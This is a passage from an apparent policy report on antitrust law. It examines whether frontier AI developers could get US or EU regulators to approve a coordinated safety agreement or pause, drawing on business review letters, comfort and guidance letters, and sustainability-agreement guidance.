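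An outside body could do the same for unreleased AI models and tell other developers only what they need to know about a danger. But aggregation and anonymity offer less protection in an industry with only a few leading companies. If an anonymous report describes a failure in a very large new model, rivals may easily guess whose model it is.

### When the government wants companies to cooperate

Government involvement helped several applicants besides the medical suppliers of 2020. In 2002, a group of tax software companies planned to offer free online filing with the Internal Revenue Service. The Justice Department thought it significant that the tax agency would keep final control over the web page. It also noted that each company would keep the details of its free offer secret from the others until the offer was public.

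In a 1993 letter, the Justice Department did not object to the Halon Recycling Corporation's plan for an information exchange and marketing system to help users recover and recycle existing stocks of Halon-1301. Governments were phasing out this fire-extinguishing chemical because it damages the ozone layer. The agreement would make more of the existing chemical available, and the companies were not asking to stop production together.

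The drug makers' proposed agreement to hold down prices failed despite political support. In 1993 the Clinton administration was preparing health care reform, and the companies feared mandatory price controls. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, announced that it would ask for a business review letter so that they could discuss restraining prices voluntarily, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Drug Firms Seek Antitrust Law Exemption for Price-Curb Talks*.

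The association's members accounted for more than 90 percent of US prescription drug sales by value. Each company that joined would promise to keep the average annual rise in its drug prices at or below general inflation. An independent accounting firm would certify compliance, the government's auditors could inspect the records, and a company that exceeded the limit would make up for it the next year. The programme would end once health care reform took effect. Each company could decide for itself whether to join and could leave at any time.

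Anne Bingaman, who headed the Antitrust Division, answered that the government would sue if the companies went ahead. In the Justice Department's *Response To Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association's Request For Business Review Letter* (1993), she described the plan as the kind of agreement that the Supreme Court had held illegal per se. The companies wanted to limit price rises, but courts treat agreements on maximum prices as just as illegal as agreements on minimum prices, partly because a maximum can become the price that everyone charges.

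The association argued that its programme was less intrusive than mandatory controls. Bingaman replied that private companies could not collectively restrict prices as an alternative to government policy, and that the government might not impose controls at all. She also had concerns about a smaller plan, in which the companies would agree only on how to calculate, report and audit their price increases, because it would probably make an agreement on prices easier. This made agreeing on a method of measurement riskier for the drug makers than it was for the tobacco companies, which could agree on how to measure nicotine.

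Bingaman still let individual companies announce their own limits. Senator David Pryor had just sent 51 drug companies a pledge to hold price increases to projected inflation, and the White House had endorsed his effort, according to BioCentury's *Not guilty* (1993). The government could therefore support a pledge from each company while threatening to sue if the companies agreed with one another to do nearly the same thing.

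This refusal is a bad sign for a coordinated pause. The drug makers' plan was temporary, voluntary and open to government audit, and the White House shared its goal. A well-designed pause might have the same features. Although the drug makers were agreeing on prices and a pause would restrict output, the per se rule usually covers both.

### Doctors' networks and the question of market share

The Division's other clear refusal came under the rule of reason. In the 1990s, many American doctors formed networks to negotiate contracts with health insurers. In 1996, between 65 and 70 pediatricians in southern New Jersey proposed such a network, called Children's Healthcare. They would share some financial risk and develop common practice procedures, which could make their care more efficient.

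The Division found that in several communities the network would include 50 to 77 percent of the doctors providing basic pediatric care. It rejected the pediatricians' argument that they competed with family doctors and across a much larger region, because insurers did not regard family doctors as an acceptable substitute and parents did not want to drive long distances. The Division concluded that the expected savings did not outweigh the danger of higher prices, and said it would challenge the network unless the doctors changed it. According to a Department of Justice press release, the applicants' own documents "strongly suggested" that a main aim was to gain bargaining power by presenting a united front to insurers. AI developers that ask for a letter should expect officials to read their internal explanations closely.

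A week later the Division declined to clear a joint venture of five anesthesia groups that served six hospitals in Orange County, California. The groups would have negotiated only through the venture, which would have left each hospital with at most one comparable alternative. The Division also thought the groups could achieve any savings without reducing competition.

The Justice Department sometimes cleared networks that included a high share of the doctors in a specialty. The same year, it cleared one with seven of the nine dedicated colon and rectal specialists in the Phoenix area, because general surgeons did the same work and counting them reduced the network's market share to about 15 percent. It also cleared a network around Ridgecrest, California, that included nearly every local doctor. An independent messenger would carry insurers' offers to those doctors without giving an opinion,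 and each doctor would accept or reject the offers alone.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division sometimes gives no clear answer because a plan is too new to judge. In 2013 it declined to state its enforcement intentions toward an exchange that wanted to turn patent licences into tradable units. The Division saw possible benefits and thought the safeguards for sensitive information were adequate, but it was too uncertain about how the exchange would work. An unusual AI safety agreement could easily get the same response.

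### Why a high approval rate proves little

The Justice Department's digests for four periods summarise 87 letters. In 80 of them, or 92 percent, the Antitrust Division said it had no present intention to challenge the plan.

| Period | Letters | No intention to challenge | No assurance on all or part of the plan | Intends to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 21 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| 1996 | 25 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
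| 2002–2007 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008–2015 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **87** | **80** | **5** | **2** |

These numbers are weak evidence of how a doubtful plan would fare, because companies can withdraw a request before the Division publishes a refusal. Their lawyers can also stop a weak request before it reaches the government.

The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics* for fiscal years 1999 to 2008 show that the Division closed 63 requests from 1999 to 2004. It granted 43, declined to state its intentions in three and denied one, while companies withdrew the other 16. Including later figures, it granted 74 of the 129 requests it closed from 1999 to 2019, or 57 percent. Thirteen of the early withdrawals came in 2003, when the Division cut its backlog from 28 requests to six, so some of these may not have amounted to refusals.

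Some applicants also change their plans during the review. The mobile phone patent owners split their scheme into five companies to meet the Division's concerns. In 2003 BroChem proposed to run a database of chemical products and prices. At the Division's request, it added safeguards so that producers could not see one another's information. It also dropped its plan to publish sample price schedules, which had worried the Division. The Justice Department digest lists both cases as approvals, although the Division approved neither plan as first proposed.

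A perfect record of approvals can be misleading. On February 22, 1996, Gail Kursh, who led the Division's health care task force, reported in *Update on Antitrust Division Health Care Enforcement Activities* that the Division had issued twelve health care letters in the past year, "all positive". Eight days later the Division refused the New Jersey pediatricians, and the following week the Orange County anesthesia groups failed to get their assurance.

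The refusals are probably more informative than the approval rate. The drug makers and the pediatricians had lawyers and presumably thought they had a reasonable chance, so the refusals help show the limits of what the Division would accept.

### What approved agreements have in common

Companies that won approval nearly always kept control of their own commercial decisions. When the American Trucking Associations wrote model contracts for its members, it left the rates blank for each carrier to negotiate. When seven oil and oilfield service companies planned joint research on tiny underground sensors in 2007, the Justice Department noted that each could still do its own research and that the venture would not sell the results. A company in these groups could usually ignore a recommendation or pursue a rival project without breaking a promise to the others.

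The groups also limited what their members could learn about one another. They exchanged technical information that was of little use for setting prices, or figures that were old or combined. When a project needed more sensitive information, they often gave it to an outsider.

None of the 80 favourable letters approved a plan in which competitors set out to produce less or release products later. Most applicants expected to lower costs, provide better information or offer something new. The Division sometimes accepted a restriction on competition as part of a new service. In 2009 it cleared the Reliance Network, a group of regional trucking companies that wanted to compete with national carriers. A member that expanded into another's territory without consent could lose its place in the network. But the Division noted that the network would give customers another nationwide option, and that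 its members had no more than 20 percent of the market in any region.

Small market shares made approval easier in several other cases. In two letters, from 2008 and 2012, the Division relied on the 20 percent "safety zone" in its old collaboration guidelines, below which it would normally leave a joint project alone. Felstead doubts that a similar limit would help frontier developers. Because there are so few leading companies, developers would have to keep their decisions separate, as the Ridgecrest doctors did.

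## European comfort letters and guidance letters

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces EU competition law together with the authorities of the member states. For four decades it could grant companies a formal exemption for their agreement that national courts had to respect, which neither American agency offers. So many companies applied that the Commission answered most of them with informal comfort letters, and in 2004 it stopped taking applications. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreements comply with competition law, and very few have received any assurance since.

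### Notification under Regulation 17

Regulation 17 of 1962 set out how the Commission would apply what is now Article 101. Anyone could argue in a national court that an agreement broke the prohibition, but only the Commission could grant an exemption. Companies that wanted one had to notify the Commission of their agreement by describing it on an official form and handing over the documents.

Companies could ask for negative clearance, a finding that, on the facts the Commission had, the agreement did not fall under the prohibition. If the agreement did restrict competition, they could ask for an exemption on the ground that it met the four conditions. The Commission granted exemptions for a fixed period and could attach conditions to them. It could also revoke an exemption if the facts changed or the companies had misled it.

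Notifying an agreement also protected a company from fines for carrying it out while the Commission considered it. The Commission could remove this protection after a preliminary look, but it rarely did. Cautious lawyers therefore had good reason to notify even harmless agreements, and by 1967 the Commission had accumulated more than 37,000 cases.

The Commission could formally decide far fewer cases than it received. Before granting an exemption, it had to publish a summary for outside comment and consult a committee of national officials. It disposed of many cases with block exemptions, regulations that exempt a whole category of agreements. For most of the others, it used comfort letters, in which an official told the companies that the Commission saw no reason to act and was closing the file. By the 1990s, it closed more than 90 percent of cases without a formal decision.

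### The perfume cases

A comfort letter was quicker than an exemption but gave much weaker protection, as several perfume makers learned in 1980. The Commission had sent them letters saying that it saw no need to act against their practice of selling only through selected shops. French prosecutors still charged executives of several perfume houses, including Guerlain, because French law made it an offence to refuse to sell to a willing buyer. In a related case, a retailer called Anne Marty sued Estée Lauder for refusing to supply it.

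The executives and companies relied on their letters. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that these were only administrative letters giving the Commission's opinion on the facts it had. A national court could take that opinion into account but could reach a different one. In the Guerlain case, the Court added that the letters did not stop France from applying its own, stricter competition law.

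An individual exemption had more legal force than a comfort letter. While the exemption lasted, a national court could not hold that the agreement broke the EU prohibition, so a company could answer a rival's lawsuit by producing the decision. A company with only a comfort letter had to argue its case from the beginning. It could lose even if the Commission thought the agreement deserved an exemption, because a judge who found that the agreement restricted competition had no power to grant one.

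The Commission was not firmly bound by its comfort letters either. In the 1990s, for example, it went back on one it had sent to the German ice cream maker Schöller. A comfort letter therefore gave companies about as much protection as an American business review letter. Companies that needed more had to seek a formal exemption, and the Commission granted a few even for agreements to cut capacity.

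### Self-assessment since 2004

Regulation 1/2003, which took effect on May 1, 2004, abolished notification. An agreement that meets the four conditions is now valid without any prior decision, and national courts and authorities can apply the exemption themselves. A judge no longer has to strike down a beneficial agreement just because the Commission has not exempted it. But the company has to prove that its agreement meets the conditions, and it may not find out whether it has succeeded until it has acted on the agreement for years.

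The Commission wanted to focus on serious violations, and notification rarely uncovered any, since companies do not notify the authorities of secret price-fixing. In a 1999 white paper, the Commission counted only nine decisions in 35 years that had prohibited a notified agreement without a third-party complaint. The EU was also about to admit ten new member states, whose companies could have submitted thousands more notifications.

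The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) defends the change by arguing that companies can reliably assess their own agreements "in the vast majority of cases", because they are close to the facts and can consult block exemptions, court judgments and extensive guidelines. This is plausible for distribution contracts, which European authorities have studied for sixty years. Frontier developers that wanted to agree on conditions for releasing a model would have much less guidance and case law to consult.

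The reform left two ways, at least in law, to get an answer from the Commission. The first is a formal decision under Article 10 of the regulation that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions. This is the closest remaining equivalent to the old exemption, but companies cannot apply for it. The Commission can act only on its own initiative and only when the public interest requires it, and it appears never to have made such a decision.

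Companies could also ask for a guidance letter, a published letter in which the Commission answers a new or unresolved competition question. Bird & Bird's *The Informal Guidance Notice* traces this option to recital 38 in the regulation's preamble, which lets the Commission help companies that face genuine uncertainty. The Commission explained the procedure in a 2004 notice, but its conditions were strict. Bird & Bird found that the Commission never used the procedure in this form, while Noerr's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* says it hardly ever did.

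### Two letters for the pandemic

The European Commission began to give individual assurances again in spring 2020, when hospitals were running short of medicines needed to keep COVID-19 patients on ventilators. On April 6, Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, asked for comfort on a plan to increase supplies. It received the Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) two days later. In it, the Commission said that companies could no longer notify agreements, but that it had decided to make an exception for urgent projects to fight the pandemic. Competition Intelligence (2020), a law blog, compared the new process to the comfort letters of the years before 2004.

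The drug makers wanted to coordinate much of their production. They would jointly forecast demand, find out who had stocks and spare capacity, and supply one another with ingredients. They would also jointly decide which factory should switch to which medicine, so that they did not all make the same few products while other medicines ran out. The Commission acknowledged that such coordination would normally break antitrust rules, according to *EC offers antitrust reassurances to generic drugmakers cooperating on shortages* (Brennan, 2020).

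The Commission gave two main reasons for allowing the plan. Its own health department had asked the companies to cooperate and would steer the work, and the companies needed to cooperate to increase production efficiently. The association also accepted four safeguards:

- Any drug manufacturer could take part.
- The participants would keep minutes of every meeting and give the Commission copies of any agreements between them.
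- They would exchange confidential information only where this was indispensable. The association or an outside firm would collect it and pass it on only in aggregated form.
- The cooperation would end once the risk of shortages had passed, and the Commission could tell the association when that was.

The letter did not cover discussions of prices, and the companies had to promise not to raise prices by more than their costs justified.

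The comfort letter also covered manufacturers that joined later, whereas in the United States each newcomer has to file its own request. An AI safety agreement would benefit from the European approach because new frontier developers may appear after the first ones have signed.

Developers could copy all four safeguards but would find it harder to copy the purpose, which was to produce more of something that patients urgently needed. The letter shows that the Commission will let rivals decide together who makes what in an emergency, but not that it would let them agree to make less.

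In March 2021 the Commission issued another comfort letter, for an event at which vaccine developers could meet companies with spare production capacity. Some participants were competitors, and the organisers wanted to know what they could safely discuss. The Commission accepted the meetings because they could help relieve bottlenecks in vaccine production. Competitors could exchange confidential information only if doing so was indispensable to solving the supply problems, and they could not discuss subjects such as prices and sales of competing products. Like the American letter to clothing companies in 1996, this letter covered conversations that might not lead to an agreement.

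### The 2022 conditions for a guidance letter

After these letters, the Commission decided to make its permanent procedure easier to use. Its *Call for evidence* (2022), published that May, noted that earlier consultations had found support for guidance to individual businesses. The revised notice followed on October 3.

A request for a guidance letter must now pass two tests. First, it must raise a question that EU case law, published guidance and earlier guidance letters do not answer clearly enough. Second, there must be a public interest in answering it. The Commission assesses this using one or more of four factors: the economic importance of the product, especially to consumers; the relevance of the agreement's aims to the Commission's priorities or the EU's interest; the size of the investment; and how widely companies in the EU use, or may come to use, similar agreements.

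A safety agreement between frontier developers would very probably pass the novelty test. It would also have a good chance of passing the other test, since AI is economically important and the Commission could hardly say that AI safety is irrelevant to the EU. Even if an agreement passes both tests, the Commission may still refuse to answer because of its enforcement priorities. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) complained that companies had to meet strict criteria merely to be considered.

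The Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. It also normally refuses to give guidance if a similar question is before the Court of Justice, or if the agreement is the subject of proceedings at the Commission or before a court or competition authority in a member state. An American lawsuit over a safety agreement would not trigger this rule, but it might make the Commission more cautious.

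Companies may apply while an agreement is already running, or before it starts if their plans are sufficiently advanced, whereas the American agencies normally consider only future conduct. European applicants can also discuss a request informally and in confidence with the Commission's competition department before applying, and might learn that their plan has no chance without anyone else finding out.

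In the formal request, the companies must supply all the relevant facts and their analysis of how the law applies. The Commission may consult the national authorities and, in exceptional cases, ask selected outsiders for information. It sets no deadline for itself and promises only its best efforts to tell applicants what it intends to do within a reasonable time. If the companies withdraw the request, the Commission keeps what they sent and may use it to open a case against them, much as the US Justice Department can.

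### What a guidance letter protects against

The strongest protection a guidance letter gives is against fines. The European Commission commits "in principle" not to fine applicants for actions they took in good-faith reliance on the letter. The FTC has a similar rule for opinions from its commissioners, but it must notify the company before acting against it. The European Commission can investigate the same agreement and impose fines without first withdrawing or changing the letter.

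Applicants therefore have to notice for themselves when a letter no longer protects them. They cannot claim good faith if the facts have materially changed, and the letter has no effect if the information they gave the Commission was materially inaccurate. In frontier AI, a new competitor or an unexpectedly capable model could change the facts within months. Developers would be wise to describe in their request how they expect the market to develop, and to return to the Commission if it develops differently.

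The Commission can also reopen a question addressed in a guidance letter because of a complaint, a new judgment or a change in its own policy, though it will take the earlier letter into account. National courts and authorities can decide how much weight to give the letter. In this respect, a guidance letter is no stronger than the comfort letters that Guerlain and the other perfume makers held in 1980.

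Customers and rivals can still sue for damages in national courts. They can recover only their actual losses, rather than triple damages as in the United States, but group claims may be getting easier. In January 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case in which several sawmills had assigned their claims to a single company so that it could sue for all of them. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Accompanying the document Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), the Court held that national law may not prevent this if victims have no equivalent way to combine their claims and would find it impossible or excessively difficult to sue alone.

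### Electric port vehicles

The Commission issued its first two guidance letters on July 9, 2025, almost three years after revising the notice. One went to APM Terminals, a port operator that belongs to the shipping group Maersk. According to A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law*, APM Terminals and several other European operators had proposed their plan in December 2024.

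The plan concerned straddle carriers, the tall vehicles that lift and move containers around a port. Most European ports use diesel carriers, according to the European Commission. Operators hesitate to buy electric ones because they cost more and equipment from different makers does not work together. The operators behind the plan wanted to buy electric carriers jointly and agree on minimum technical standards. This would give manufacturers a more reliable forecast of demand, lower the price and make charging equipment more compatible.

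The Commission had no concerns under Article 101, provided that each operator could still buy carriers independently, that the group limited how many it bought jointly, and that the operators shared no more sensitive information than necessary. The letter is valid for five years and covers only the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

Unlike the port operators' minimum standards, which limit what they buy, a shared safety standard for AI models would limit what the developers sell. The letter is still useful to developers as an example of rivals agreeing on a technical minimum, with the Commission's approval, partly to achieve a public goal.

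### Car makers' patent talks

The other letter concerned standard-essential patents, which cover inventions that a manufacturer must use to follow a technical standard, such as one for mobile communications. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the industrial group Thyssenkrupp wanted to negotiate licences for such patents together. They asked the Commission for its opinion in December 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission clarifies rules for licencing negotiation groups*. Germany's competition authority had said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the group, according to Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025).

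Companies that combine as buyers can force a seller's price down, much as companies that combine as sellers can force it up. The Commission therefore set limits on the group:

- It may negotiate only over standards that are not specific to the car industry.
- Its members may account for no more than 15 percent of total demand for licences to the patents in question.
- Other companies in the sector must be able to join, and negotiations must be voluntary.
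- Members may exchange only the information they objectively need, and none that is commercially sensitive.

The first two limits presumably work together. Car makers would account for most of the demand for a technology used only in cars, but much less of the demand for one also used in every phone. In the second case, a patent owner could refuse the group's offer and still keep most of its market.

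The applicants' law firm, Gleiss Lutz, says the Commission found no restriction by object and thought harmful effects unlikely. Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory* similarly concludes that the group is not a buyers' cartel if it keeps to the strict conditions.

IP Europe, which represents patent owners that collect licence fees, including Nokia and Ericsson, objected on the day the Commission announced the letter. MLex's *IP Europe opposes EU-backed carmaker patent pool, citing antitrust risks* (2025) reports the association's warning that the car makers could push fees below a fair level, which would threaten innovation and harm consumers. A patent owner with the same objection could take it to a national court, which would not have to follow the Commission.

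The Commission accepted joint negotiation because the group would be small and voluntary. The US Justice Department had been stricter in 2006, when it counted VITA's ban on joint royalty talks in favour of VITA's patent policy. Frontier developers would find it hard to use the Commission's reasoning, because a safety agreement that covered only 15 percent of the market would leave out most of the models it was meant to make safer.

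Both groups of applicants waited about seven months, close to the average that White & Case calculated for American business review letters. Steptoe calls this relatively quick, but it is a long time for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The Commission can move much faster when it wants to, as it did when it replied to the drug makers in two days.

Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* notes that both projects were open and voluntary and dealt with purchasing or negotiation further up the supply chain. Neither group agreed on what its members would charge customers or how much they would sell. Each project also served a policy the Commission already supported. The Commission published the full text of the car makers' letter that September and said in it that the project would help the EU reach its green and digital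 goals, according to MLex's *Car industry sees full EU antitrust guidance on patent-licensing group* (2025).

### No new letters, and a reform still to come

A&L Goodbody reports that the Commission wants to use guidance letters more often, particularly for sustainability agreements. But no guidance letter from 2026 appears to have become public by early December, and none of the letters issued since 2020 concerns AI. An AI developer may still have asked for one, since the Commission publishes the letters it issues but the notice does not provide for publishing rejected or withdrawn requests.

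The Commission is also revising Regulation 1/2003. It opened a public consultation on July 10, 2025, and 73 companies, law firms, associations and others responded, according to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026). In its consultation paper, the European Commission (2025) identified two main areas for change: parts of its own procedures, and the risk that national authorities will apply competition law differently. Participants at a workshop that December discussed how the Commission collects evidence, handles complaints and imposes urgent measures. The main aim is to speed up investigations, and the Commission has shown no sign of wanting to bring back notification.

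The European Commission planned to publish its antitrust review proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Even under that timetable, the member states were not expected to agree on a text before 2027. Until they do, a frontier developer that wants an individual assurance from the Commission will have to apply under the 2022 notice.

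## Guidance on sustainability agreements

An authority issues a business review letter or a guidance letter to one group of companies about one plan. It can also publish in advance what it will accept for a whole class of agreements, so companies can check their own plans without applying. Since 2020, authorities in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Union have written such guidance for sustainability agreements, in which competitors cooperate to serve an environmental or social aim. Companies still in doubt can ask for an informal view of their plan.

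European authorities, unlike the US Supreme Court in the engineers' case, will consider whether a public benefit can justify a restriction on competition, but they disagree about which benefits count.

### The European Commission's 2023 chapter

In June 2023 the European Commission revised its Horizontal Guidelines, its general guidance on cooperation between competitors, to include a chapter on sustainability agreements. The chapter defines sustainable development broadly, as using today's resources without compromising future generations' ability to meet their own needs. Its examples of qualifying aims include cutting emissions, upholding human rights, ensuring a living income, improving animal welfare and fostering resilient infrastructure. The list does not mention AI safety but is open-ended, so developers could argue that preventing a model from helping someone attack a power grid serves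 future generations at least as well as reducing packaging waste.

The Commission gives four examples of agreements that fall outside Article 101 altogether:

- agreements only to obey precise requirements in a binding international treaty that a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced
- agreements about companies' internal conduct, such as banning single-use plastics from their offices
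- databases of suppliers or distributors with good or bad practices, if each company still decides whom to deal with
- campaigns to raise awareness across an industry, if they do not advertise particular products jointly

The first exclusion would be very useful to frontier developers if a treaty set precise limits on AI models, because they could agree to obey the treaty even where a government failed to enforce it. The database exclusion might help them share warnings about suppliers with poor security, but they could not reveal which suppliers they used themselves.

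Any other agreement is still subject to competition law, even if its aim is good. But if the companies show that sustainability is their main object, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine its actual effects instead of treating it as a restriction by object. The companies lose this advantage if they are using the aim to disguise price fixing or a limit on output or innovation.

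### The soft safe harbour for standards

Competitors often pursue sustainability by agreeing on a standard, such as a minimum amount of space for farm animals. The Commission considers a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

- The process of choosing the standard is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
- Companies that stay out are under no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
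- Participants may bind themselves to the standard, but each remains free to exceed it.
- They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard requires.
- Everyone has fair access to the finished standard, including companies that want to adopt it later.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

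The Commission calls this a "soft safe harbour". It can still step in if a standard turns out to harm competition. A standard that misses a condition needs an individual assessment but is not presumed unlawful.

In one of the Commission's invented examples, every breakfast cereal producer agrees to cut excess packaging from about 15 percent to no more than 3 percent. The agreement covers the whole market, but it qualifies because wholesale prices fall slightly and each producer is free to cut its packaging further. A common test for dangerous AI capabilities might also qualify if it cost little compared with building the model. The leading developers would probably have a combined market share above 20 percent, so they would have to show that the standard did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. That could be hard if the standard made models refuse many legitimate requests, although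 the developers might argue that safety is part of quality.

The safe harbour does not cover agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned. This is slightly in tension with the Commission's statement that competitors may use a standard to phase out unsustainable products. The difference seems to be that a phase-out replaces one version of a product with a better one, while an output limit leaves customers with less. Developers who agreed to withdraw models that failed a test would want evidence that customers had safer models to switch to.

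Signatories also may not agree to directly pressure a competitor to keep products that don't meet the standard off the market. The Commission treats such an agreement as a restriction by object, which is a problem for AI developers, who would most want to influence the rival that refused to sign. It takes the same view of agreements to do no more than the legal minimum, citing its 2021 decision on car emissions. Developers who secretly agreed not to test more thoroughly than the law required could hardly defend that as cooperation on safety.

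### How the Commission counts benefits

If a sustainability agreement restricts competition, the companies can seek an Article 101(3) exemption. The Commission's example is an agreement among nearly all washing machine producers to phase out their least efficient models within two years. These models make up about 35 percent of sales, and people who would have bought one pay at least €40 to €70 more for a more efficient machine. The average buyer recovers the extra cost within one to two years through lower electricity and water bills, and the machines last at least five years. A buyer who paid €60 more and saved €30 a year would be €90 better off after five years.

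The Commission thinks this agreement would probably qualify for an exemption. The producers had already tried advertising, without success, and they would still compete on price and innovation. The example resembles CECED, a real agreement between appliance makers that the Commission exempted under the old notification system.

The Commission calls lower bills an individual use value benefit, because the buyer gains from using the product. It also counts "non-use" benefits, which arise when people willingly pay more for a product because it does less harm to others. Companies can measure these with surveys of what consumers would pay. Finally, it counts collective benefits, such as cleaner air, which reach people whether or not they care about the product. Companies may rely on any combination of the three.

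Any benefit must be "objective, concrete and verifiable", and companies must discount benefits that arrive later. They must also show that they could not achieve the benefit in a less restrictive way. The Commission generally expects each company to act alone where customers want sustainable products, but accepts that an agreement may be necessary when the first company to act would be at a disadvantage. It also accepts that agreements for collective benefits often have to cover much of the market. If only two of ten producers gave up their polluting machines, customers could buy from the other eight. An AI developer that slows down alone faces the same difficulty.

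An agreement is not indispensable if it only makes each company do what the law already requires of it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a safety agreement would have to go substantially further, or reach the goal faster or more cheaply.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) tested a real agreement in this way in 2015. Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors wanted to improve chickens' lives under a plan called the Chicken of Tomorrow. *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018) describes the new standard. Farmers would keep 19 birds per square metre instead of 21, and use a slower-growing breed that lived for 49 days instead of 37 to 42. The standard also covered antibiotics, feed and emissions.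 By 2020, all fresh chicken sold in supermarkets would have to meet it.

The supermarkets together sold 95 percent of the country's fresh chicken, so shoppers would have had almost nowhere else to buy the ordinary kind. The companies therefore needed an exemption and had to show that the plan was worth its cost to consumers.

The ACM's economists surveyed 1,603 people, asking them to choose between chicken products with different features and prices. Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* gives a simplified example. One chicken lived for 40 days and costs €8 per kilogram, while another lived for 45 days with more space and costs €10. Someone who picks the second is willing to pay at least €2 more per kilogram for the improvements. With enough of these choices, economists can estimate what consumers as a group would pay for each feature.

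| | Euros per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Extra that consumers would pay for animal welfare | 0.68 |
| Extra that consumers would pay for environmental measures | 0.14 |
| **Total value to consumers** | **0.82** |
| Estimated increase in the shop price | 1.46 |
| **Shortfall** | **0.64** |

Consumers would have paid 64 cents per kilogram more than the improvements were worth to them, so the plan failed. The ACM counted animal welfare only to the extent that shoppers valued it, as Bos and colleagues point out, and did not ask how much the chickens would gain.

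The ACM also doubted that the companies needed to act together. Respondents to the survey said they would pay far more for chicken with the Better Life label, whose birds had a covered outdoor area, so a supermarket could presumably profit from selling it without an agreement with competitors. The ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* said that removing regular chicken from the shelves went too far, and that better information would help sell the alternatives.

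The survey figures are somewhat doubtful. One estimate was that shoppers would pay €11.99 more per kilogram for chicken with the Better Life label than for regular chicken, which is hard to believe. Bos and colleagues also report that legal experts challenged the €1.46, because the companies had agreed on what supermarkets would require from suppliers, not on the shop price.

Other critics thought the ACM had asked the wrong question. In a poll that an environmental group commissioned after the decision, 65 percent of Dutch people supported the agreement, according to NL Times' *Survey* (2015). The two surveys do not necessarily contradict each other, because people may want a rule that applies to everyone and still buy the cheaper chicken as long as shops sell it.

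Chicken welfare improved even without the agreement. By July 2017 every Dutch supermarket chain had its own brand of chicken based on the Chicken of Tomorrow concept. Later, the ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reported that virtually all varieties on sale met higher welfare standards than the blocked plan would have required. The ACM saw this as evidence that competition can make production more sustainable. That is a fair point, but other factors also contributed. Campaigners had publicly shamed supermarkets that sold cheap chicken, and Bos and colleagues think the failed plan gave the industry a shared standard to follow.

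Frontier AI developers could not count on the same result. A shopper who pays for better chicken gets the benefit whatever other shoppers buy, but someone who pays for a safer AI model is still exposed to the dangerous models that other people use.

### Benefits to people outside the market

The main dispute about sustainability agreements is whether benefits to the public can offset harm to the people who buy the product. Suppose 10 million people in a country of 50 million buy a product. An agreement to make it cleaner costs each buyer €10 a year, or €100 million in total. Every resident gets cleaner air worth €3 a year, or €150 million in total. The country gains, but the buyers get only €30 million of the benefit and are €70 million worse off.

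The European Commission would reject this agreement unless the buyers gained in some other way, because it requires the overall effect on consumers in the relevant market to be at least neutral. It counts collective benefits only as far as they reach those consumers, who must belong to the group that benefits or substantially overlap with it. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. But if European shoppers buy clothes made from sustainable cotton, the environmental benefit goes mainly to people who live where the cotton grows, so it counts only if the shoppers are willing to pay for it.

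This protects buyers from companies that would charge them for a public good they never chose. Voters can remove a parliament that imposes such a cost, but they do not elect supermarkets. The ACM had said that chicken welfare was a matter for policymakers. However, pollution mostly harms people who are not party to the sale, so an authority that considers only buyers may ignore most of the harm an agreement would prevent. In *Revised draft Horizontal Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, a submission with the environmental law group ClientEarth, Holmes (2022) welcomed the Commission's recognition of collective benefits for consumers.

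The ACM's draft guidelines, first published in 2020, went further than the Commission. They proposed counting benefits to society as a whole for some agreements that reduce environmental damage, even if buyers were not fully compensated. According to Conventus Law, the Commission declined to follow because it feared this would lead to many more claims of this kind. The law firm Stibbe reported in *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* that the ACM then planned to align its guidance with the Commission's.

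After the chicken case, the Dutch Social and Economic Council, a government advisory body that includes employers, unions and independent experts, proposed a compromise. The government would state the public interest explicitly and let companies regulate themselves under set conditions. A competition authority would then not have to decide for itself how much chicken welfare matters. Under the same approach, it would not have to decide how much to worry about AI, which it is even less equipped to judge.

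### Britain's exception for climate change

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published its *Green Agreements Guidance* on October 12, 2023. Its summary lists agreements that are unlikely to cause concern, including non-binding industry targets, joint work that no participant could do alone, and the phasing out of unsustainable products. Agreements that raise prices or reduce choice, quality or output need closer study.

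For most environmental agreements, the CMA weighs the harm to a product's buyers against the benefits to the same buyers. The law firm Travers Smith explains that a benefit to the UK or the world "in the abstract" is not enough. But if an agreement helps combat climate change, the CMA can count the benefits to all UK consumers. It would therefore count the full €150 million in the example above if the benefit came from slowing climate change, but only €30 million if it came from cleaner air.

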